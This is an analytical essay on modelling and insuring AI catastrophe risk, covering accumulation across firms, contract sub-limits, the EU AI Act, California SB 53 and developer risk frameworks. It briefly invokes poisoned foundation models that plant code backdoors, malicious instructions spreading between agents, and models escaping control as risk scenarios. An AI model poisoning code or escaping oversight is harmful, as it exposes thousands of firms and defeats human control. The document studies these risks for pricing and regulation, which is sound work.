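The event set is the easiest part of a scenario model to start. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum's *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a paper from the cyber-risk modelling company CyberCube, lists several ways the AI supply chain could fail. Someone might poison a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which other companies build products), a widely used connector might have a flaw, or a model might go offline or be withdrawn. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 was withdrawn after being available for three days in June 2026, and it returned on 1 July after negotiations with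 the US government.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds events that involve no single supplier, such as malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another or a court ruling that makes thousands of companies liable at once. Researchers have demonstrated some of the technical attacks, but none has yet caused a major loss.

Nobody can know whether an insurer's list of scenarios is complete. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, US insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

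Event rates are much harder to estimate. Outages are frequent enough to count, but a poisoned foundation model has no loss record. Even a good estimate could soon be out of date, since developers replace models every few months. Frequent replacement can also lower the risk, because a hidden flaw has less time to spread before someone rebuilds the software around it.

The exposure map has large gaps. Laux and colleagues say that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show what for. A firm that uses a model to summarise meetings could look the same as one that lets it approve payments. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly finds that insurers can't see which models their clients run or how they govern them. Insurers could ask in a questionnaire, but the answers would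 soon be out of date.

The best data for the damage function concern outages, because companies know roughly what an hour of downtime costs them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests estimating other losses from similar incidents without AI, such as data breaches or bad professional advice. This is a reasonable way to estimate the cost of one mistake, but less so when thousands of firms make the same mistake in the same week and compete for the same lawyers and engineers.

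Damage also depends on the type of fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that most application developers keep a backup model from a different provider. A backup should greatly reduce the cost of an outage, but it can't remove a backdoor that the first model has already written into a company's software.

An insurer also has to know whether it would pay for the loss. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They found that many older policies neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude AI losses. They relied on public marketing and filings, so their comparison can't establish what an insurer would pay on a particular claim. One faulty model could lead to claims under cyber, professional liability and directors' policies, so an insurer that checked only its cyber policies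 would miss the other claims.

### One thousand firms and one shared cause

Accumulation changes the tail even when each firm's own risk stays the same. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, their average total loss is $10 million a year, regardless of how the losses are related.

If the losses are independent, about ten firms have a loss in a typical year, and more than 18 do in fewer than 1% of years. If all the losses have one shared cause, no firm has a loss in 99% of years, and every firm loses $1 million in the remaining 1%. In a more realistic case between these two, a shared event with a yearly chance of 0.1% hits every firm, and the rest of each firm's 1% risk is independent.

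| How losses occur | Average total | 99% VaR | 99% ES | Chance of losing more than $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $10 million | $18 million | $19 million | less than one in a million |
| One-tenth of the risk shared | $10 million | $17 million | $116 million | 0.1% |
| All of the risk shared | $10 million | $0 | $1 billion | 1% |

Moving a tenth of the risk to a shared cause multiplies the ES by six and slightly lowers the VaR. An insurer that priced each firm separately would charge the same premiums in all three cases. Its claims record would be little help, because the middle case has a 99% chance of no shared event in ten years.

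Selling more policies doesn't protect an insurer against losses that share a cause. If losses are independent, going from 1,000 insured firms to 100,000 cuts the typical yearly variation from 31% of the average to 3%. But if they share one cause, the loss in a bad year grows a hundredfold along with the premiums. Insurance normally depends on losses being mostly independent, so Leung and colleagues consider reliance on a few foundation models the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI.

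Modellers often represent dependence with a copula, a function that combines separate loss distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. The choice of copula affects how likely extreme losses are to occur together. Under the common Gaussian copula, the chance that one firm has an extreme loss when another does falls towards zero as the losses become more extreme, unless the correlation is perfect. Under the t copula, that chance stays above zero. But *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper on pricing software subscriptions with insurance methods, warns that there isn't enough loss history to estimate this dependence for AI catastrophes. The middle row of the table is easy to calculate from the 0.1%, but that figure can't yet be estimated from claims records.

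### The case for modelling anyway

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, gives the fullest argument for building these models despite the missing data. One reason is that three foundation model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect at one could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Another is that the worst losses appear to be rising. For example, a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in Google's AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

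The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls it a share of deployments in one place and a share of the market in another. The paper also says that nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents depend on the same three providers. The market is clearly concentrated, but a market share doesn't show which firms depend on which model for which tasks, and an exposure map needs that information.

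Growth in the worst losses is a separate problem from accumulation. A $50 million lawsuit over one chatbot is a severe loss, but it isn't an accumulation unless the same fault leads to many such lawsuits. An insurer can limit its exposure to a single severe loss by selling smaller policies, but a thousand small policies could still all pay out because of the same fault.

Under the proposal, modelling firms and academic groups would write formal AI catastrophe scenarios, as Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge have done for cyberattacks. Each scenario would define the event, explain how losses spread, and estimate the 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year loss and the capital an insurer would use up. Insurers would also map their clients' dependence on particular models, cloud providers, tools and data sources.

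This work could help reduce the risk as well as price it. A map might show that half of an insurer's clients use the same connector, making it an obvious candidate for security testing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also recommends research into circuit breakers that would slow or isolate groups of agents that behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading. No single company has much reason to pay for these measures, but an insurer that covers thousands of companies might.

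Its pricing formula seems less suitable for this risk. The formula multiplies a client's expected loss by several factors, including one for accumulation. A careful client with a fifth of the usual expected loss would therefore pay a fifth as much for accumulation risk, even if a backdoor in a shared model would cost it as much as it would any other client. A separate charge for the shared event would avoid this.

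Many of the contributors have a commercial interest in the report's conclusions. The lead author, Cristian Trout, and two others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops a safety standard for AI agents and would benefit if insurers adopted it. Others work for insurers, brokers, AI developers and Moody's Analytics, and Moody's is one of the modelling firms the proposal calls on to build scenarios. The report discloses the first conflict where it compares safety standards, and notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all its claims. These interests are a reason to check the report's most encouraging evidence, though they don't make its argument wrong.

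### What nuclear insurers got right

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers estimated the frequency of serious nuclear accidents at about one in 400 reactor-years when there was very little data. A government report of the time estimated one in 20,000, and a later study found that the insurers' estimate was closer. Insurers may also be able to price AI catastrophes without a loss record.

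Its source is an earlier paper by Trout, who completed that research before joining the company. The insurers' figure in that paper comes from a 1981 study, which inferred it from their premiums. But premiums also cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have believed that accidents were rarer than one in 400. The study also appeared two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, whereas the government's figure came from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The insurers' apparent foresight may therefore be partly due to their already knowing about the accident.

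The later study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1992, used actual incidents, and its results favoured the insurers. A longer record is less favourable to them. By one count, the world's reactors had eight core-damage accidents in a little over 15,000 reactor-years, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years.

| Estimate | Frequency of core damage | Compared with the world record |
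|---|---|---|
| Insurers' premiums | 1 in 400 reactor-years | almost 5 times too high |
| Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | about 11 times too low |
| World record | 1 in 1,900 reactor-years | – |

The insurers still did better, and they erred on the safe side. But with eight accidents, the 95% interval for the true frequency runs from about one in 950 to one in 4,300, so both estimates fall outside it. The comparison is also rough, because the worldwide record includes reactors unlike the American ones and decades in which safety improved. The true American rate around 1980 may have been closer to the insurers' figure.

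Reactors are also easier to learn from than foundation models. A fleet of 70 reactors accumulates 400 reactor-years in less than six years. Three AI providers would need 133 years to accumulate 400 provider-years, and their products would be completely different by then.

Nuclear insurers never had to price the largest accidents in full. US law combined private cover with a government backstop, and the insurers' pool has barely raised its maximum inflation-adjusted cover since 1957. This precedent shows that insurers can make a useful estimate of how often a catastrophe will happen if a contract caps their losses.

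### Capping a loss without a probability

The reinsurer Gen Re, which insures other insurers, argued in August 2026 that contract limits are the only reliable protection against the largest AI losses. It compares bets on two urns of 20 marbles each. The first urn holds one amber marble, so the fair price of a bet on drawing amber is easy to calculate. The mixture in the second urn is unknown, so the fair price can't be calculated. Gen Re argues that a failure at a widely used foundation model is like the second bet because it has never happened at scale. Any figure a catastrophe model produces for such a failure comes from an assumption.

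Gen Re uses the example of a hypothetical insurer with 10,000 cyber policies. Each policy costs $15,000 a year on average and pays up to $2 million, so the insurer collects $150 million a year in premiums. About 2% of clients have an ordinary incident each year, at an average cost of $250,000. The insurer can use its own records to predict the resulting $50 million in annual losses well.

Suppose 4,000 of the clients use the same AI coding assistant, and someone has poisoned its model so that it writes hidden backdoors. If an attacker used all the backdoors at once, the insurer could owe 4,000 × $2 million, or $8 billion, which is more than 50 years of premiums. Nobody can say how likely this is. But if each policy paid at most $100,000 for losses from a shared software supplier, the insurer would owe no more than 4,000 × $100,000, or $400 million, however likely the attack was.

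That would be about 267% of a year's premiums. Ordinary incidents add 33%, for a total of 300%. Gen Re chose the sub-limit with this in mind, because many reinsurance contracts for cyber policies stop paying at around 300% of the premiums the reinsurer receives. An insurer that didn't know which clients used the assistant could assume that all 10,000 did, which gives a limit of $1 billion.

The calculation is sound, but lower limits protect the insurer, not its clients. If each of the 4,000 firms lost $2 million, they would bear $7.6 billion of the $8 billion themselves. The harm to the economy would be the same, and some of the firms might fail. Gen Re also has a financial interest in lower limits, since they reduce what a reinsurer pays on the policies it reinsures.

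The cap applies to each event, so two faults in the same year could cost twice as much. Courts also have to uphold it. After the COVID-19 lockdowns, courts ruled against some insurers who believed their policies excluded pandemics. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that insurers can't enforce an exclusion for faults in a supplier's model unless logs let investigators trace the error to that model. Other kinds of policies may cover the same event without a cap.

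An insurer still has to estimate the probability of the loss to price the $400 million it has agreed to cover. The table shows the expected yearly cost of the backdoor, spread over all 10,000 policies, for three guesses at that probability.

| Yearly chance of the event | Cost per policy at full limits | Cost per policy with the sub-limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $800 | $40 |
| 1 in 100 | $8,000 | $400 |
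| 1 in 20 | $40,000 | $2,000 |

At full limits, whether the policy is viable depends on the guessed probability, because the average premium is only $15,000. With the sub-limit, the insurer could be wrong by a factor of 50 and still lose less than $2,000 a policy on average. A sub-limit therefore makes a poor estimate of the probability tolerable, but the insurer still needs an estimate.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends excluding accumulation risks that insurers can't yet cover, including failures of upstream AI providers, and describes today's exclusions and low limits as reasonable for a young market. Unlike Gen Re, it argues that insurers should move beyond them. Gen Re is right that any estimate of a 1-in-250-year loss would be mostly guesswork for now, as the invented model above shows. But an insurer can estimate how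 much a given fault would cost without knowing its probability, and it needs that estimate to choose a sensible cap.

### Borrowing a distribution from something similar

Perrier proposes making up for the lack of data by borrowing "lookalike" distributions from processes similar to AI that have a longer record. The analyst fits a curve to those data and uses it in a simulation until real AI losses accumulate. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* describes this as the only option available for AI catastrophes and suggests cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and problems after the release of new models as sources.

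Two software disasters show how uncertain such an estimate can be. Trout puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion and that of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at tens of billions. If these were the only comparable events in ten years, the estimated rate would be one every five years. But two events in ten years are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every 40 years to seven every ten years. An analyst who chose the decade because it contained both disasters would overestimate the rate.

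The choice of comparable risk matters even more for severity. Suppose that the 1-in-10-year loss is $10 billion and that larger losses follow a power law. The tail exponents that Chen and Wang collected for cyber losses are around 0.65, while the highest for banks' operational losses is about 1.2. The 1-in-250-year loss is then about $1.4 trillion with an exponent of 0.65 and about $146 billion with an exponent of 1.2. Both kinds of loss are plausible models for AI failures, and the record of AI failures so far does not show which is better.

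The borrowed data must also measure the kind of loss being modelled. Industry estimates put the insured cost of NotPetya at about $3 billion and that of CrowdStrike at no more than $1.5 billion, far below the total cost of either event. An insurer would greatly overestimate its own losses if it used the total costs. The insured costs would be too low for a government estimating the overall harm.

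Scenario models based on older kinds of loss are most convincing for AI failures that closely resemble those losses. An outage at an AI provider is much like a cloud outage, and a backdoor in AI-written code is much like one that arrives through a software update. But no older process closely resembles an AI model giving subtly wrong medical or legal advice to millions of people for a month without anyone noticing.

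### What the published AI scenarios measure

Laux and colleagues sort AI losses into six families: legal exposure from a model's design, bad output, bad automated decisions, physical harm, attacks that use or exploit AI, and failures in the AI supply chain. They also provide a grid of these families against 11 types of insurance, where each insurer can mark each combination as covered, excluded or unclear. The grid helps insurers find forgotten exposures, but the paper gives no event rates or modelled losses. Its examples include real amounts, such as a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic and a $25.6 million fraud that used fake video, but these are single incidents and don't show the combined cost of one event that affects many firms.

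In 2025, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the Lloyd's market, collected 144 responses to a survey on AI losses. Only four of the survey's 65 scenarios received enough answers to report, between six and 19 each. The association rated each scenario from 1 to 5 for how plausible it was and how large a loss it might cause, then multiplied the two ratings.

| Scenario | Plausibility | Size of loss | Overall score |
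|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's clients bad advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| AI malfunction causes system downtime | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| Self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| Recall of a defective product that AI designed or made | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

The association says these ratings are opinions rather than actuarial calculations, and that underwriters have little data on claims or on how clients use AI. Multiplying the ratings also has the same defect as in failure mode and effects analysis. A scenario with the lowest plausibility and the largest possible loss would score only 5, which the association's scale classes as "low" impact.

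Averaging also hides disagreement about the tail. Over a third of respondents expected system downtime to cause a loss of about 15% of the policy limit, and a quarter thought the loss might reach the full limit, but the average rating was "minor". The survey measured losses as a share of one policy's limit, so it doesn't distinguish an outage at one company from an outage at thousands.

The four scenarios are therefore most like a rough version of a catastrophe model's damage function. To draw an exceedance curve, a modeller would still need a yearly rate for each event and the number of policies it would affect.

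### Losses too large for insurers

Even a perfect model wouldn't make the largest losses on the curve insurable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that private insurers will provide limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion, and almost none above that. Current policies have limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover for the lawsuits they face, which involve far smaller harms than these catastrophes.

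For the largest losses, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop. A catastrophe bond pays investors high interest, but they lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. To set the interest rate, investors need an estimate of the disaster's probability, which Gen Re believes nobody can supply. A government backstop can start without that estimate, as the US backstop for terrorism insurance did after 2001, but taxpayers then bear an unpriced risk.

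## Laws and assessment frameworks that combine probability with severity

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm includes damage to health, safety and fundamental rights such as privacy. The Act bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk, sets requirements for high-risk ones and leaves minimal-risk ones unregulated.

In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) find that "probability", "severity" and "combination" each have several possible meanings, and that the EU has published no method for calculating risk. These gaps matter because a company whose system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses can take it out of that class by concluding that it poses no significant risk. They warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever meaning gives the lower risk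 class.

### One failure probability, from a query to a year

Suppose that a system fails on one query in 10 million and that the failures are independent.

| Use counted | Queries | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 1 | 0.00001% |
| One person, ten queries a day for a year | 3,650 | 0.04% |
| A service with 10,000 queries a day, for a year | 3.65 million | 31% |
| A service with a million queries a day, for a year | 365 million | almost 100% |

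All four rows describe the same model, so a company could truthfully report the first figure and a regulator the last. Expected harm is ambiguous in the same way. If each failure costs €1 million, the expected loss is 10 cents a query, or €365,000 a year for the smaller service. A limit on probability therefore means little until the regulator states the exposure it applies to. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which seems sensible because one user and a whole country face different risks from the same system.

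An estimate based only on past counts is zero until the first failure, which creates another loophole: a company can keep its estimated risk at zero by collecting little data. Using an upper bound reverses this incentive. By the 3/n rule, 100 tests without a failure give a bound of 3%, and 10,000 give 0.03%.

Severity is even harder to measure, because money is a natural unit for damage to property but not for damage to free expression. The European Commission concluded in its assessment of the Act that it couldn't calculate a monetary value for effects on fundamental rights, although an EU court once awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully sent abroad. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, perhaps with a coarse scale. However, they also want regulators to weigh a system's expected risk against its benefits and the cost of regulation, and regulators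 can't calculate expected risk from a ranking.

### Three ways to combine them

Even when people agree on the figures, the class depends on the rule for combining them. In the table, system A is the smaller service described above, and B and C are two other systems. All the figures are invented.

| System | Chance of harm in a year | Size of harm | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | €1 million | €365,000 |
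| B | 0.01% | €1 billion | €100,000 |
| C | 1% | €100 million | €1 million |

One possible rule multiplies probability by severity and classifies a system as high-risk if the expected harm is above €300,000 a year. That includes A and C but leaves out B, which could cause by far the largest loss. A severity-first rule might be limited to harms above €10 million and then require a yearly chance of at least one in 100,000, which would include B and C. A probability-first rule might be limited to systems with at least a 10% chance of harm and then require the harm to exceed €100,000. That would include only A, or no system at all if the company measures probability per query.

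Expected harm is the area under the exceedance curve for the year's total loss. The severity-first rule uses the curve to find the probability of exceeding a fixed loss, while the probability-first rule uses the loss at a fixed exceedance probability, which is the VaR.

Gasiola and colleagues say that the order of the two steps matters. It does here, because the two rules use different cut-offs. If they used the same two cut-offs, a system would have to pass both in either order, and the result would be the same.

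Some argue that the EU AI Act implicitly puts severity first, and its structure mostly supports this. With some exceptions, it bans the police from using live facial recognition and similar identification in public places, however unlikely harm is in a given case. Its list of high-risk uses also starts from severe effects, and only afterwards can a company argue that harm is unlikely. But a system's purpose also matters. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons.

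### California's severity threshold

California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk using numerical severity thresholds. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A risk is catastrophic if such a model would materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

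On an exceedance curve, this threshold is a vertical line at 50 casualties or at $1 billion. The $50 million failure in the worked example is far to the left of it. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the relevant curve is the one for the year's largest event, not the year's total. The definitions don't explain where one incident ends and another begins. If a faulty model cost 4,000 firms $500,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but someone would have to decide whether that was one incident or 4,000.

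The statute requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but sets no numerical probability, so the phrase could describe a yearly chance of one in 100 or one in 100,000. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but they choose those thresholds themselves.

The threshold also doesn't distinguish between losses above it, so a $1.1 billion loss counts the same as a $100 billion loss. A disaster of that size counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Bad medical advice that killed 60 people would probably fall outside the definition.

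The 50-casualty threshold was negotiated. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the figure as 100, while another gives 50. If casualties followed a power law with an exponent of 1, halving the threshold would double the probability of a qualifying event.

### Thresholds that developers set

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with part of the AI Act, comes closer to requiring a curve. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk, but they can give the estimate as a word such as "moderate". The code's only numerical example uses placeholders, "X-Y%" for probability and "X-Y EUR damage" for severity.

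Developers also decide what level of risk is acceptable. They must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, justify them, and leave a safety margin for errors in their tests. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* nevertheless calls the code a major advance, because companies have typically just compared test results with capability thresholds.

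Company frameworks still rely on such thresholds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses capability levels, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* considers how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) described in May 2026 as still the foundation of its approach, allows the release of a model with "High" capabilities only once the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. None of these definitions includes a probability of harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares several such frameworks, including one from xAI with a quantitative threshold for biological and chemical risks. That threshold limits how often a model answers restricted questions in tests, so it is a failure rate rather than a yearly chance of harm.

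A capability threshold is much easier to test than a probability of catastrophe, but the risk from a fixed capability changes with the number of users, their intentions and the safeguards around the model.

### R-BED: stress scenarios in place of a tail figure

When no loss distribution is defensible, Srivastava's R-BED replaces VaR and ES with stress scenarios and bounds. The evaluator must record at least one scenario for every severe or irreversible harm, and for any system with authority to act at scale. The scenarios must cover causes that could produce many losses at once, such as the failure of a shared component.

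Without such an assessment, the claim that the organisation could withstand the loss is "unresolved". R-BED forbids full deployment while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved, even if the expected loss is low.

The evaluator sets the highest acceptable failure rate before testing, and the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher. The same caution applies to combining safeguards. Suppose one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%. If their failures were independent, they would fail together 2% of the time, but without evidence of independence, R-BED allows for a joint failure rate of up to 10%.

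R-BED also separates failures from harm. In an invented example, an agent fails in 4% of sessions, 80% of the failures cause harm, and the average harm is 60 units of money, so the expected loss is 1.92 per session. With a limit enforced outside the model, only 1% of failures cause harm, though the average harm rises to 70. The expected loss falls by almost 99%, to 0.028 per session, while the failure rate stays at 4%.

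Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether R-BED improves decisions. A company could also abuse it by choosing a stress scenario that it already knows it can survive. R-BED partly guards against this by requiring that some evidence about severe harms come from outside the team that built or runs the system, but it still depends on someone imagining the right scenario.

### Multiplying probability, severity and reach

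Nagaraj and Lee, whose formula for expected harm multiplies these three factors, build up the probability from the individual steps that an agent takes. If each step has a chance h of being harmful and the agent takes T steps before anyone reviews its work, the chance of at least one harmful action is

p = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

They state that when h is small, doubling the number of steps raises this probability "super-linearly", meaning that it more than doubles. The formula gives slightly less than double. If the probability over T steps is p, the probability over 2T steps is 1 − (1 − p)², which equals 2p − p². The table shows the effect when h is 0.1%.

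| Steps | Chance of a harmful action | Chance with twice as many steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.99 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 86.5% | 1.37 |

The probability less than doubles because some runs that go wrong in the second half had already gone wrong in the first. Longer unsupervised runs are still riskier. The probability could also more than double if later steps were more dangerous than earlier ones. For example, if h rose to 0.2% per step after the first 100 steps, the chance over 200 steps would be 26%, compared with 9.5% over the first 100.

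The severity factor accounts for recovery. If a company has a 90% chance of noticing a harmful action in time and an 80% chance of then repairing the damage, it repairs 72% of the harm on average, leaving 28%. For an irreversible action, the chance of repair is zero, so noticing it sooner doesn't reduce the harm.

A more serious problem is that the three factors tend to rise together. Suppose that attackers target 3% of an agent's sessions.

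| Session | Chance of a harmful action | Loss per account | Accounts reached | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (97%) | 1% | $1,000 | 10 | $100 |
| Under attack (3%) | 10% | $2,000 | 50 | $10,000 |

The true average loss is $397 a session, and three-quarters of it comes from the attacks. But multiplying the average probability (1.27%), the average loss per account ($1,030) and the average reach (11.2 accounts) gives only $147. Nagaraj and Lee themselves warn against multiplying averages this way. In their simulation, which also uses invented parameters, the true expected harm is 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks affect the tail far more, causing 98% of the worst 1% of episodes.

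R-BED's version of the formula avoids the error because it measures severity only among failures that caused harm. In the example, sessions with a harmful action lose about $31,260 on average, and 1.27% of that is $397. An evaluator therefore needs records that link each failure to its own loss. Separate averages from a red-team test, a cost survey and a list of permissions don't provide that link.

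### Should regulators set a number?

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that developers state their risk tolerance as a probability and a severity over a period, such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage a year. Where severity is hard to measure, developers could limit the probability of a scenario described in words. Several limits on probability and severity would form a line that the exceedance curve must stay below, like the one Farmer proposed for reactors.

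In this framework, the tolerance then determines how effective the safeguards must be. Suppose the tolerance is a 0.1% annual chance of a $1 billion loss, and a model without safeguards would have a 2% annual chance of causing one. The safeguards must then prevent at least 95% of such losses. A capability threshold can trigger safeguards, but it doesn't show how effective they need to be.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts at Oxford that favoured expressing risk in numbers where possible, citing nuclear safety and aviation. Numbers make it clear whether a safeguard lowers the probability of harm or its severity, and using them requires an open decision about how much risk to accept. Regulators can also use them to estimate the combined risk from all developers, which they can't do with ratings such as "low". If ten developers each have an independent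 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is about 1%.

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, accepts that numerical thresholds measure risk most directly but objects that future risks are too complex and uncertain to estimate reliably. In the example, if experts' estimates of the 2% ranged from 0.02% to 20%, the model might need anything from no safeguards to safeguards that are 99.5% effective. A company that reported the lowest estimate would appear to have met a precise standard. Gen Re's case for capping insurance losses is based on the same doubt about invented probabilities.

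This is a strong reason to distrust the estimates but a weaker reason not to set a limit. How much risk to accept is a political choice, and a government can make it without knowing how dangerous any particular model is. It could also require developers to use the high end of the range. In the example, they would have to show that their safeguards stop 99.5% of attempts, which takes about 600 independent simulated attacks without a success. Running that many tests is feasible, whereas waiting for enough catastrophe-free years is not. But the simulated attacks have to resemble real ones, and a single exaggerated estimate at the high end could keep a useful model off the market.

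Caputo and colleagues expect numerical risk estimates to work best for cyberattacks, because reporting systems already exist and smaller incidents will probably come before larger ones. They accept that estimates for other risks have unacceptably large error bars, and that harm to public information or fundamental rights may not be measurable. For those risks they recommend tiers based on written scenarios and, as a last resort, capability thresholds.
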